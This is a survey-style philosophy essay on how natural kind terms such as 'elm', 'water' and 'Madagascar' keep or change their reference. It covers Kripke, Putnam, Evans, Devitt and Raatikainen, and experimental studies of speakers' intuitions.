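Burge's patient both borrowed the word "arthritis" and accepted his doctor's correction. On Devitt's view, he would still have meant arthritis if he had rejected the correction and insisted that medicine was wrong about the disease. Someone who thinks that deference, rather than borrowing, preserves a word's reference would have to say that the stubborn patient was no longer talking about arthritis, which makes it hard to see what he and the doctor were arguing about.

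### How far borrowing extends

Kripke applied his picture to both names and natural kind terms. In his comments on Gómez-Torrente, Raatikainen sees no principled reason to allow reference borrowing for names but not for natural kind terms, even when most of a speaker's beliefs about the kind are false. Elsewhere he imagines medieval peasants in northern Europe who have heard their priest read about gazelles, cedars, spikenard and alabaster from the Song of Songs. They may not know which of these are animals, plants or minerals, but Raatikainen thinks they can still use the words to refer. He admits that the Bible's translators complicate the example, and that a community listening to the original Hebrew would be a clearer case.

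The peasants lack even a broad category for what they are talking about. Kripke had raised a similar possibility in a footnote. A mathematician's wife hears her husband muttering the name "Nancy" and wonders whether Nancy is a woman or a Lie group, a type of mathematical structure. Kripke asks why her use of "Nancy" should not count as naming. If it does not, he says, the reason is not that her reference is indefinite. Even if whoever introduced the name used a category such as "woman", it does not follow that everyone who picks up the name must know the category.

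Words for artefacts, the things people make for a purpose, are a harder test. A sloop is a boat with a single mast, a mainsail and a jib (a sail in front of the mast). Devitt finds it plausible that people can borrow the word, since many could not give this definition. But he notes that he and Sterelny wondered in their textbook whether anyone can acquire "sloop" without associating it with "boat".

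Suppose a boy reads that a sloop came in on the evening tide, takes sloops to be seabirds and asks where they lay their eggs. If a speaker can borrow a word's reference without any true belief about the kind, his question is about boats. If he must associate the word with boats, it does not refer to sloops when he uses it. A false belief about the category would then defeat his meaning, though a false belief about the number of masts could not.

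This would concede only a little to the description theory. "Boat" is true of canoes and ferries as well as sloops, so the boy's word would still need the chain of speakers to refer to sloops in particular. But the chain would not be enough unless he also knew the category. Ruth would pass such a test for "elm", because she knows that elms are trees. Putnam set a lower standard for reference, at least for natural kinds, since even his man with the snowball could refer to tigers.

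The boy's response to a correction would not settle the matter. He might say "I thought sloops were birds", which suggests that he had been wrong about sloops, or "I thought 'sloop' meant a kind of bird", which suggests that he had misunderstood the word. Raatikainen believes that speakers can borrow any sort of term, even "bachelor", without knowing the description that goes with it. Devitt is less sure, especially about basic words such as "boat" and "weapon", which don't fall under an obvious broader category the way "sloop" falls under "boat". He thinks that people have no strong intuitions about these cases, and that philosophers need evidence of how speakers use the words.

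## When does error change or destroy a word's reference?

Because Ruth borrowed "elm" from other people, her mistakes about elms need not affect what the word refers to. Devitt considers this undemanding borrowing, rather than naming ceremonies, the most novel part of Kripke and Putnam's theory. But borrowing can only pass on a reference that a word already has. Mistakes can still change or destroy that reference if they affect the contact between the word and the things it stands for.

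### How "Madagascar" came to name an island

Evans raised the best-known example in 1973. "Madagascar", or an earlier form of the name, once stood for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what some sailors had told him and wrote of Madagascar as an island, and the name now stands for the island. Nobody intended this change, since Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did and his readers meant to use it as he did. If such intentions were enough to preserve reference, people who talk about Madagascar today would be talking about part of the mainland.

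The real history of the name is more complicated. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) notes that the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias, who reached the island around 1500, at first called it Saint Lawrence, although his maps probably showed a large island named Madagascar off the African coast. *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess, 2014) suggests that the decisive change came in the sixteenth century. But Evans's objection requires only that a name can change its bearer by mistake. In his invented example, two babies are accidentally swapped after their mothers name them, so the man everyone calls Jack is not the baby who was given that name.

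The same thing could happen to a kind term. Suppose collectors looking for tambers go to the wrong valley and send home the seeds of a different tree. Nurseries sell the seedlings as tambers, botanists study them under that name, and everyone forgets the original trees. After a century, "tamber" surely means the nursery tree.

Noonan reports Kripke's answer in *The Problem of Reference Change*. It relies on a case in which observers mistake a man raking leaves for Jones, so their intention to use "Jones" for Jones conflicts with their intention to talk about the man they see. Normally the first intention prevails, but Kripke suggests that if a whole community habitually uses a name for something it has misidentified, the habit can override that intention. He admitted that this was vague. Michael Dummett had objected that an intention to preserve a word's reference may fail, and that the theory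 becomes trivial if it adds that the intention must succeed.

### The dominant source of information

Evans thought Kripke had put the causal link in the wrong place. According to the University of Washington's *Evans*, Kripke's link runs from the naming of a thing to later uses of the name, whereas Evans's runs from the thing to the information speakers associate with the name. For Evans, a name refers to the dominant source of that information. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island, so the name refers to the island.

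Something can be the source of information that doesn't fit it. If a traveller mistakes a lemur for a small bear, his report is false, but the lemur is still its source. Evans compares this to vision, where people see whatever causes their visual experience, not whatever best matches it. His account therefore allows most of a community's information about something to be false.

In another of his examples, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Decades later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the oldest villagers mistakenly call him "Turnip" because they believe the young man has come home. If they die having told the younger villagers little about the young man, the hermit becomes the dominant source of the younger villagers' information, and the name comes to refer to him. If they passed on many stories that still matter to the village, the name continues to refer to the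 young man, and the younger villagers would admit that the hermit is not Turnip if they learned the truth.

Noonan objects that this account may be a description theory after all. Evans explains dominance by how speakers would react if they learned the facts. But a description theorist can use the same reactions to decide which descriptions, including ones that mention causes, carry the most weight. The dominant source would then always be the thing that fits the descriptions with the most weight. Evans's defenders could reply that speakers' reactions are only evidence of which source is dominant. But they would then need another way to measure dominance, and Evans does not supply one.

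### Repeated contact with the thing

Devitt's solution relies on the groundings a word gets after its original naming. Raatikainen (2021) explains in *Natural kind terms again* that this multiple grounding can shift a word's reference as well as make it more definite. If sailors look at the island and call it "Madagascar", their use helps ground the name in the island. The reference is indeterminate for a period, then shifts to the island once enough people have used the name this way.

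This explains why only some misapplications affect a word's reference. When Ruth points at a beech and calls it an elm, her mistake has almost no effect because people have applied the word to elms for centuries. The collectors' mistake mattered because nurseries and botanists went on to apply "tamber" to the wrong trees thousands of times, while nobody applied it to the right ones. A word keeps its reference only if most of its applications to things people encounter continue to involve the same thing or kind.

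Michaelson objects that Devitt's account, like the cluster theory, requires a complicated weighting, in this case of old uses against recent ones. The account also implies that sailors who had lived on the island for months, calling it "Madagascar", were still saying false things about the mainland.

Michaelson instead allows people to name things unintentionally, and uses later events to distinguish such namings from mere mistakes. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" was the first instance of scat music only because other singers took it up. Similarly, the first sailor to call the island "Madagascar" began a new practice if people went on using the name for the island, and merely made a mistake if they didn't. Michaelson prefers to say that a sailor whose use caught on was taking part in both the old practice and the new one.

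Devitt's lack of an exact threshold is not a serious fault, because a gradual change can be real without one, as when Latin became Italian. Michaelson's view avoids weighing old uses of a name against new ones, but only by making what the sailor was talking about depend on what other people did later. Later events can plausibly settle whether a song began a style, but it is harder to accept that they settle whether a sentence was about an island.

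### No kind, two kinds and two quantities

Sometimes a word has no kind to refer to. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. There is no such substance, so "phlogiston" never referred to anything. A student who borrowed the word from the best chemist in Europe would not have referred to anything with it either.

The chemists' false theory alone was not enough to cause this failure. Joseph Priestley believed in phlogiston and called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but gave oxygen a name that means "acid-producer", because he wrongly thought all acids contained it. Raatikainen thinks both men still referred to oxygen. They had samples of the gas, but nobody could have had a sample of phlogiston because it does not exist.

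Description theorists have also tried to explain the difference. *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, by Iikawa and Sasaki, describes Stathis Psillos's theory that a kind term refers to whatever fits its core causal description, which gives the properties that explain how the kind behaves. Nothing fits the core description of phlogiston, so on this theory "phlogiston" does not refer. But Psillos thinks that "luminiferous ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, because the core description of the ether was that light travels through it. Iikawa and Sasaki object that Lavoisier's core description of oxygen included being the source of acids, which is false of oxygen. Psillos's theory therefore implies that Lavoisier did not refer to oxygen, even though he was one of its discoverers.

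The word "jade", Putnam's example, had two minerals to refer to instead of one. Kripke considered what would have happened if gold had also turned out to be two substances. According to Jacob McDowell's *Externalism without Essentialism*, Kripke thought people might have said that there were two kinds of gold, or stopped using the word. People accepted that there were two kinds of jade, and the word kept its reference, but a stone could no longer count as jade because of a hidden nature that all jade shared.

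Wikforss (2005), in *Naming natural kinds*, argues that externalism cannot adequately account for words such as "jade", "air" and "sand", which look like natural kind terms but don't name a natural kind. She recommends reconsidering description theories. Jade gives them some support, because the stone's look and feel must help determine what the word applies to, a role that a shared nature was supposed to fill. But appearance is not always needed for this when one kind turns out to be two. Biologists long treated African elephants as a single species, until genetic studies around 2010 persuaded them that forest and bush elephants are separate species. "African elephant" still applies to both, and both are elephants by descent as well as in appearance.

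Hartry Field's example, the word "mass" in Newton's physics, is harder. Physicists now distinguish a body's proper mass, which does not depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed:

relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. For an airliner, the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion. At 87 per cent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is about twice the proper mass.

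Newtonians believed that a body's mass stays the same however fast it moves, which is true only of proper mass. They also believed that its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. Field concluded that nothing determined which quantity their word "mass" referred to, and that it partially referred to both. Newton could still use the word to say true things, such as "Jupiter has more mass than the moon", which is true whichever quantity we choose.

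"Mass" cannot apply to both rest mass and relativistic mass in the way that "jade" applies to both jadeite and nephrite. A piece of jade can be either mineral, but every moving body has both masses, and their values differ. The Newtonians mistakenly assumed that all their uses of "mass" involved a single quantity.

### What pointing leaves open

Samples that all belong to one kind also belong to many others. Suppose explorers point at a Sumatran tiger and say, "Let's call that kind of thing a tiger." The animal is a Sumatran tiger, a tiger, a big cat, a mammal and an animal, so pointing at it cannot by itself settle which kind they have named. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because to name the species, the explorers have to pick out the animal *as* a tiger rather than as a mammal or a Sumatran tiger.

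More samples would help. So would foils, which are things the explorers refuse to call tigers. Suppose they add a Siberian tiger as a second sample, and use a lion and a wolf as foils:

| What "tiger" might mean | Does it include both samples? | Does it exclude both foils? | Is it still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumatran tigers | no | yes | no |
| Tigers | yes | yes | yes |
| Big cats | yes | no, it includes the lion | no |
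| Mammals | yes | no, it includes both | no |
| Striped animals | yes | yes | yes |
| Tigers born before the naming | yes | yes | yes |

The explorers could use a zebra as a foil to rule out that the name refers to all striped animals, but no samples and foils available to them would rule out that it refers only to tigers born before the naming. To rule that out, they have to intend to name a certain sort of kind, such as a species.

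Devitt and Sterelny accept that people who ground a word must think of the thing under some general category, which apparently has to be true of it. As Raatikainen reports, they admit that this takes them part of the way back to the description theory. Their theory is a hybrid: the category helps to fix the reference, but a category such as "animal" is not enough to identify tigers, and people who borrow the word do not need to know it.

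Putnam's robot cats are a problem for the hybrid theory. If the first people to use "cat" meant it to name a kind of animal, but the things in front of them were robots, a strict version of the theory implies that "cat" has never referred to anything. Putnam and Kripke thought people would instead say that cats had turned out not to be animals. A looser category, such as "thing that moves about by itself", would allow for the namers' mistake, but it would rule out fewer of the wrong kinds, and the category must still be narrow enough to pick out a kind.

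Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher's account, which Raatikainen favours, does better. On their view, the namers notice that certain properties regularly occur together, such as a tiger's shape, stripes and roar. They guess that some underlying property is among the causes of each, and they name the things that have it. They need not know what that underlying property is, or even whether it belongs to an animal or a machine. If their guess is wrong, the word may fail to refer, or people may find another role for it, as they did for "jade".

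A purely causal theory would not need any such guess or category. On one version, each natural kind has an essence, a property that makes something a member of the kind, and the essence of the sample determines what the word refers to. Iikawa and Sasaki object that if tigers, mammals and animals all have essences, the same question arises about which essence the explorers named. The explorers could intend a particular level of classification, but this would work only if all kinds formed a single hierarchy, and scientific kinds do not seem to. Newtonian fluids, for example, belong to the classifications of both physics and chemistry.

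Another response is to accept that a new word partially refers to several kinds and becomes more definite as people use it. Iikawa and Sasaki object that the English word "water" would then have partially referred to both H2O and XYZ in the sixteenth century, when nobody could tell them apart. This does not follow, because no English speaker had ever come across XYZ, whereas every moving body the Newtonians weighed had both kinds of mass. Partial reference better describes what the explorers achieve with a single tiger. They have begun to name tigers, and later uses can rule out lions.

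Iikawa and Sasaki's own solution combines Psillos's theory with temporal externalism, the view that later events partly determine what earlier speakers referred to. On their view, Lavoisier referred to oxygen because later chemists arrived at the right core description of it, so his mistake about acids does not matter. But if later scientists determine what he referred to, it is hard to see how they could be wrong about what he had discovered. The proposal also seems to do little to explain what a word refers to when a community names a kind of tree and dies out before any scientist studies it. Stanford and Kitcher's account avoids both problems because it relies only on the samples and on what the namers were trying to do with them.

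### Whether externalism needs hidden essences

In Stanford and Kitcher's account, people who introduce a kind's name guess that there is something under the surface for it to refer to. Häggqvist and Wikforss (2018), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, argue that Kripke and Putnam's account requires much more. They think it depends on micro-essentialism, the view that all members of a kind share a microscopic structure that explains their visible properties and that they could not have lacked. They consider this view untenable. Species are one difficulty for it, since they evolve and it can be hard to say when a new one has begun. Häggqvist and Wikforss conclude that some form of description theory should return. They favour a cluster theory in which some descriptions count for more than others and descriptions need not concern visible properties.

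Raatikainen replies that critics of externalism run three questions together:

1. Can a description help to fix a word's reference when people introduce it?
2. If so, does the word come to mean the same as the description?
3. Does every competent speaker then associate the description with the word?

Kripke and Putnam can answer yes to the first question. Description theorists must also answer yes to the other two, and Raatikainen finds almost no argument for those answers in Häggqvist and Wikforss. He gives the example of uranium, which people first knew as something that coloured glass yellow. Most people who use the word today think of radiation rather than glass, but nobody connected uranium with radiation until about a century after Martin Klaproth named it in 1789.

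Raatikainen also denies that externalists need microscopic essences. The members of a kind may instead share an ancestry, or a loose cluster of properties, none of which every member must have. This cluster view differs from the cluster theory of reference because nobody has to know what is in the cluster. For example, people could talk about "mountain sickness" for centuries before anyone could say what it was. Miners in parts of central Europe died of it from the sixteenth century, but doctors didn't identify it as lung cancer until 1879, and nobody discovered radon, now the accepted cause, until 1899.

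Kinds may even depend on people's interests, as the philosopher John Dupré holds. Gardeners and botanists, for example, may classify the same plants differently. But once an interest is fixed, people can still be wrong about which plants belong together, and Raatikainen thinks the arguments from ignorance and error require only this. Martí and Carl Hoefer instead defend the idea that kinds have essences, supporting Kripke and Putnam's account of natural kinds as well as their account of the words for them.

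McDowell doubts that externalists can give up essences with so little loss to their view. Putnam later rejected Kripke's claims about what is true in every possible world, and held that what counts as the same substance depends partly on people's interests. McDowell argues that this left Putnam without support for his claim that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, and unable to guarantee that scientific words keep their reference when theories change. If chemists in 1750 and 1950 had different standards for what counts as the same substance, there is no obvious reason the later standard should apply to the earlier word.

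Raatikainen answers a related objection with an argument from Gregory McCulloch. We can stipulate that XYZ is a radically different substance from water, and only someone who thinks that things that look alike are always of the same kind could call that impossible. This shows that kinds can differ in hidden ways, but not that a word introduced before anyone could detect a particular difference already applied to only one of the kinds, so McDowell's worry remains for some words.

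"Fish" may be a word whose reference has changed. Kripke thought the biologist who denied that whales were fish was correcting a mistake. Sepetyi (2022), in *Anti-Kripkean Intuitions*, replies that people may once have used "fish" for any animal with fins and a certain shape that lived in water. If so, whales were fish in that sense, and the word has since changed its meaning. As Iikawa and Sasaki point out, fishes are so diverse that they may have no shared essence, which makes Sepetyi's interpretation hard to rule out.

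Ruth's case does not depend on how philosophers settle this, because foresters could tell elms from holm oaks long before anyone knew about genes. If there are no essences, externalists may have to accept that some words were less definite in the past than Putnam supposed, but they can still deny that Ruth means holm oak.

### One speaker's error and shared error

Whether a mistake affects what a word refers to depends on who makes it as well as on what it is about. Some people anchor the word, which means that their dealings with the kind keep the word attached to it. For "elm", these people include foresters, botanists and nursery workers. The same mistake can have different results depending on whether Ruth makes it alone or they all make it:

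| Mistake | If only Ruth makes it | If everyone who anchors the word makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Elms are evergreen | "Elm" means elm, and she is wrong about elms | "Elm" still means elm, and they are all wrong about elms |
| Holm oaks are elms | "Elm" means elm, and she misapplies it | If they apply the word only to holm oaks for long enough, it comes to mean holm oak |
| Two unrelated kinds of tree are a single kind, "elm" | She is wrong about how many kinds there are | The word covers both kinds, or its reference is divided or indefinite |

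As the first row shows, everyone can share a mistake about a kind without changing what its name refers to. Everyone could be wrong about the colour of gold, and Lavoisier was wrong about what oxygen does, but in both cases the samples still connect the word to the right substance. A shared error threatens a word's reference when it concerns which things the samples are, whether they belong to the same kind, or whether the kind exists at all.

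Whether an error changes a word's reference depends less on how many people make it than on whether other speakers rely on them. Millions of people who had never looked closely at an elm could share Ruth's belief without changing what "elm" means, because they would still rely on those who deal with the trees. A few collectors with the wrong seeds could start a change in "tamber", because everyone else relied on them. Ruth could begin to affect what "elm" means if she opened a nursery and sold holm oaks as elms. At first, her customers would have bought the wrong trees. But if her nursery became the only source of "elms", and nobody remained who knew the old ones, the word could eventually come to mean holm oaks.

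## What do ordinary speakers judge and say?

Much of the case for externalism relies on claims about what people would say. Kripke expected the newspapers to announce that gold had turned out to be blue, and Putnam expected English speakers to deny that the liquid on Twin Earth was water. Neither ran a survey, but since the 1990s psychologists and philosophers have presented similar stories to ordinary speakers and found that they agree with Kripke and Putnam less often than most philosophers had assumed.

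### The Gödel story and how to test it

In 2004, Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students in the United States and Hong Kong stories based on Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt. They asked whom a speaker was talking about when he used the name: the man who made the discovery, or the man who stole the credit. The American students gave Kripke's answer, the man who stole the credit, a little over half the time, and the Hong Kong students about a third of the time. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues concluded that philosophers should stop using theories of reference to argue for conclusions about other things, because those theories rest on intuitions that vary both between and within cultures.

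Martí and Devitt objected to the question the students had to answer. It asks for a judgement about language, and people who speak a language well may still be poor judges of how its words refer, just as people who ride bicycles well may be unable to explain how a bicycle stays upright. Martí and Devitt wanted evidence of how people use words. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, compare three methods, which Ruth's case can illustrate:

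- In a judgement test, researchers describe Ruth and ask which trees she is talking about when she says "elm".
- In a truth-value test, they ask whether a statement such as "Ruth is wrong about elms" is true or false.
- In a usage test, they ask people to write something about Ruth's remark and then look at how those people use the word "elm".

Philosophers disagree about whether truth-value tests, which ask people to judge whether a sentence is true, test how people use words. Machery and two colleagues, who used such a test in 2009, said it did, and Martí disagreed. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, sided with Machery. Someone who calls "Elms are evergreen" true is in effect asserting that elms are evergreen, and so is using the word "elms", if only implicitly. But the researchers chose the sentence, and people tend to agree with what they read, so Devitt and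 Porot prefer to let people produce their own sentences.

Tests of how people use names supported Kripke. Devitt and Porot gave participants statements that would be true if the description theory were correct. Answers went against the theory 95 per cent of the time for "Tsu Ch'ung Chih", a name from Machery and colleagues' Chinese version of the Gödel story, and 81 per cent of the time for "Ambiorix", another historical name. Domaneschi, Vignolo and Di Paola (2017) also had people produce sentences containing names. Devitt cites both studies as confirming Kripke's judgements about everyday speakers who are ignorant or mistaken.

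### Whether catoblepas exist

Devitt and Porter hoped that a usage test would vindicate the causal theory for kind terms too. They adapted a story from Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon's *Ambiguous Reference*. In the story, medieval scholars described an animal they called "catoblepas". It resembled a bull, had scales on its back and poisonous breath, and could not lift its heavy head. No such animal has ever existed. But historians have discovered that the scholars based their descriptions on wildebeest they had seen and misunderstood, for example by taking the rough manes for scales.

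Like Kripke's story about the explorers and the tigers, the story describes a community that has encountered a kind and believes mostly false things about it. On the description theory, there are no catoblepas, because nothing fits the description. On the causal theory, catoblepas are wildebeest, and the scholars were wrong about them.

Devitt and Porter recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. One participant said that catoblepas were wildebeest and still roamed Africa, while another said that they had never existed. The researchers discarded 27 answers as unclear. Of the remaining 53 answers, 30 (57 per cent) fitted the causal theory and 23 fitted the description theory, a split that could easily have arisen by chance.

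They then gave the same story to new participants, this time with two statements to judge. The first was that catoblepas were real animals that people in the Middle Ages had described falsely, and the second was that catoblepas did not really exist.

| How participants saw the statements | Participants | Accepted "real but falsely described" | Accepted "did not really exist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two | 38 for the first, 40 for the second | 89% | 82.5% |
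| "Real" first, then "did not exist" | 31 | 90% | 48% |
| "Did not exist" first, then "real" | 31 | 77% | 77% |
| Both together, free to choose both | 40 | 60% | 45% |

People mostly accepted whichever statement they saw first. Of the 62 who judged the statements one after the other, half contradicted themselves, all but one by calling both statements true. Yet participants who were asked to rate their confidence gave an average of more than 8 out of 10.

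Some of the answers that seem contradictory may be consistent. One participant explained that the creature did not exist as described, but was an actual animal that people had described inaccurately. Kripke could accept both parts of that explanation. If participants meant this when they agreed that catoblepas "did not really exist", their agreement does not support the description theory.

Devitt and Porter attribute much of the confusion to their own test. The participants had met the word "catoblepas" only moments earlier, so it had no settled meaning in their language and they had to guess what the researchers meant by it. Devitt and Porter still count the guesses as indirect evidence, because they think people would give a new animal word the same sort of meaning as other animal words. Some participants gave "catoblepas" a descriptive meaning.

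Defenders of the causal theory cannot explain the result entirely by the word's unfamiliarity. On their view, Ruth can borrow "tamber" from a single sentence in a novel. If the participants had borrowed "catoblepas" in the same way, they should have concluded that it referred to wildebeest. Devitt and Porter reply that people who can borrow a word need not do so, and that the medieval scholars may have introduced "catoblepas" as a descriptive term, much as biologists use "predator" for any animal that preys on others. This reply is reasonable, but in making it they concede that someone who hears a word from other speakers may not use it with a reference fixed by its history.

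The experiment also shows that usage tests still require some judgement, because someone has to interpret what people write. One participant wrote that catoblepas were actually wildebeest, "so there is no such thing as Catoblepas". A graduate student who independently classified the 80 answers agreed with the researchers on 58. All the disagreements were about which answers to discard.

### Two meanings, or one meaning with two parts

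If both description and causal history affect what people say, two theories could explain how. According to the ambiguity theory, a kind term has two meanings. In one sense, "water" applies to whatever looks and behaves like water, and in the other it applies to whatever has water's hidden nature. According to the hybrid theory, the word has a single meaning, and both appearance and hidden nature help determine what it applies to.

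Genone and Lombrozo support a hybrid theory in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012). In two experiments, which included invented terms such as "tyleritis", they asked people to judge what concepts referred to. Individual participants relied on both descriptive and causal information, so a split between people who always follow descriptions and people who always follow causes does not explain the mixed results. The researchers found no reliable difference between natural kinds and kinds that depend on a definition.

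Nichols and colleagues defend the ambiguity theory, on which a natural kind term has a causal-historical reading in some conversations and a descriptive one in others. Devitt and Porter describe earlier work that also suggested ambiguity. In 1996 the psychologists Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton tested Putnam's idea that cats might turn out to be robots. Only 58 per cent of responses in one experiment, and 76 per cent in the other, agreed with the causal theory. Many people gave the same verdict on two conflicting statements: that Tibby is a cat, though not a mammal as we had thought, and that Tibby is a robot controlled from Mars and not a cat. Braisby and colleagues inferred that people were switching between two interpretations of "cat".

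Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, gave people the chance to say outright that a word had two senses. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. One group read about a sample from Twin Earth that looked and behaved exactly like gold, a tiger or water but had a different underlying nature. A comparison group read about a sample that differed from the kind in appearance too. Participants could say that the sample simply was a member of the kind, that it simply was not, or that it was in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, was not. The first group, whose samples looked right, answered as follows:

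| Sample | In one sense yes, in another no | Simply a member | Simply not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only about a quarter to a third of participants chose Putnam's answer, shown in the last column. However, the figures in the first column probably overstate how many people think the words have two senses. The comparison group's samples had neither the appearance nor the nature of the kind, so they should not have belonged to it in any sense. Between 15 and 25 per cent of that group still chose the answer with two senses. Some people may choose it because it sounds thoughtful or lets them avoid committing themselves.

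In another experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of this answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For samples that looked right, they agreed slightly with both, with an average rating of 4.73 for the claim that the sample was in one sense a member and 4.39 for the claim that in another sense it was not. Tobia and colleagues take this to favour two senses, but concede that strong agreement would have been better evidence. They also consider that people may have been describing a borderline case. Someone might say that a man who is five feet eleven is tall in one sense and not in another, although "tall" does not have two meanings.

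The setting also mattered. Tobia and colleagues gave another 456 participants stories set in a university or a town. In the water stories, the university had to provide its students with water for a practical test, while the town had banned unapproved home pools of water. The gold and tiger stories followed the same pattern. Participants were more willing to count the sample as a member of the kind in the town than in the university. In a more realistic version, a laboratory modified the genes of salmon so that the fish grew all year round but were otherwise indistinguishable from ordinary salmon. Both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale, were more willing to call the fish salmon when they were for sale at a farmers' market than when they were for scientific tests.

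Devitt and Porter consider the salmon experiment the best evidence that description matters, because it uses a familiar word and a believable story. But in the story, the laboratory reports that its fish are not in the same scientific category as salmon, and that this does not matter for any other purpose. Participants who answered differently in the two settings may simply have been following the laboratory's advice.

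The ambiguity theory also has to explain why people don't notice the ambiguity, as English speakers do with the two meanings of "bank". In an experiment by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009), people could answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", but only 17 per cent did. Devitt and Porter argue that an ambiguous word needs two regular uses, and that nobody regularly uses "salmon" in one sense for fish that look like salmon and in another for fish with a salmon's hidden nature. But they think "water" may be ambiguous for chemists, who could use it one way in the laboratory and another way at home.

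*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports a further test with 600 participants. They read about newly discovered samples that looked just like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, then answered one of three sets of questions about whether the samples belonged to that kind. The results did not support the ambiguity theory, and fit the view that only underlying nature determines whether something belongs to a kind. Since Tobia and colleagues used similar stories and got a different result, the wording of the questions may explain much of the disagreement.

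### When the hidden nature is right but the appearance is wrong

Twin Earth stories describe a sample with the right appearance but the wrong nature. In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä also tested samples with the right nature but the wrong appearance. Participants read that H2O on another planet was, for some mysterious reason, a greenish solid at temperatures up to about 800°C and lay around in lumps. If hidden nature alone determines what counts as water, the lumps are water. Participants also read similar stories about four other kinds, including tigers. They both judged statements and produced their own.

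The ordinary Twin Earth stories strongly supported Kripke and Putnam, because people required a sample to share the kind's deep structure. But the researchers concluded from the reversed stories that a sample must also have some of the kind's familiar appearance. Haukioja and colleagues also found that the more a new sample resembled standard ones, the more willing people were to count it as a member of the kind. These graded judgements are awkward for any theory on which a thing either belongs to a word's extension or does not, whether the theory defines the extension by descriptions or by hidden natures.

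Devitt and Porter reply that the green lumps are a poor test. A substance's hidden nature is supposed to explain how it looks and behaves. If a substance is solid at temperatures that would turn ordinary water into steam, and nothing in its surroundings explains the difference, people may reasonably suspect that its nature is not quite the same as water's. They would then refuse to call it water for a reason that Kripke and Putnam could accept. Devitt and Porter recommend stories about living things instead, since everyone knows that surroundings affect how an animal grows. If people denied that an animal was a tiger just because an unusual environment had changed its appearance, that would be stronger evidence against the causal theory.

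No participants in this study contradicted themselves, unlike those in the catoblepas experiments. This supports Devitt and Porter's suggestion that unfamiliar words caused much of the earlier confusion.

### What people call water

In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people how much H2O they thought familiar liquids contained. If "water" applies to whatever is mostly H2O, people should think that the liquids they call water contain more H2O than the ones they do not. Her participants estimated that tea was 91 per cent H2O and salt water only 83 per cent, yet salt water is water and tea presumably is not. They also believed that most of the liquids they did not call water were more than half H2O. Malt concluded that what people call water depends more on a liquid's place in everyday life than on how much H2O it contains.

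According to *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025), the linguist Barbara Abbott answered that tea and coffee are also water, but that people use a more informative name when there is one. A waiter who brings a customer tea and calls it "water" misleads the customer, even if what he says is strictly true. So a word may be true of something even if people do not apply it. Abbott's answer is less convincing for tea than for mineral water, since most people would deny outright that a cup of tea is a cup of water.

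Mazzuca and colleagues repeated Malt's tasks with Italian speakers, comparing chemists with laypeople. Chemical composition played a larger part in the chemists' judgements, particularly when they decided which sentences about water were acceptable, but even their idea of water only partly matched H2O. The groups also differed in which examples of water they considered similar. The laypeople rated both "water" and "H2O" as more abstract than the chemists did.

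The chemists and the laypeople may still mean the same thing by "water". People rate seven as a more typical prime number than two, but they know that both are prime. Ratings of how typical or familiar something is can likewise show how people think of a kind without showing where they draw its boundary. Malt's comparison of tea with salt water is better evidence about the boundary, because it concerns what people call water.

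Mazzuca and colleagues also describe a study, led by Machery, of how people in ten countries judge natural kinds. In one story, an explosion turned lemons into something like oranges. In another, scientists discovered a substance that looked, smelled and tasted exactly like water but had a different chemical structure. Compared with Americans, Indonesian and Indian participants gave more weight to hidden nature in the lemon story but less in the water story. More educated people gave hidden nature more weight, especially in the water story. Putnam's intuition about Twin Earth may therefore come partly from school chemistry as well as from the meaning of "water".

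### What the experiments mean for Ruth

In most of these experiments, participants judge whether an unusual sample belongs to a familiar kind. Ruth's case is different because the trees are ordinary elms but her beliefs about them are unusual. Someone who thinks that the Twin Earth liquid is water could still agree with Kripke that Ruth is wrong about elms.

Even if appearance helps to determine what a word applies to, Ruth's belief that elms are evergreen could change what her word "elm" refers to only if her own description counted. Finding that people care about the familiar look of water or salmon does not show that it does. The stories about gold, tigers and water use properties that nearly everyone associates with those kinds and that ordinary samples really have. Elms have both the right ancestry and the appearance that foresters associate with "elm", and holm oaks have neither. So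 Ruth's word still means elm on a hybrid theory that relies on shared descriptions, and it means elm in both senses on the ambiguity theory.

The catoblepas experiments concern false beliefs shared by everyone who used the word in the Middle Ages. They provide some evidence against the claim that a word always keeps its reference when nearly everything a community believes about a kind is false. Ruth's case is different because her community knows a great deal about elms. The usage tests with names are closer to her case because they concern speakers with false beliefs about a person, and their results favour Kripke.

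Devitt and Porter also give a reason to expect "elm" to behave more like a name than "water" does. They suggest that descriptions matter most for kinds that people deal with in everyday life. People drink water and cook salmon, so they care how these things look and taste. When a kind interests scientists but is of little use to other people, those people are more likely to borrow the word. Devitt and Porter list "elm" and "aluminium" among the words for which borrowing is most plausible, and recommend testing them.

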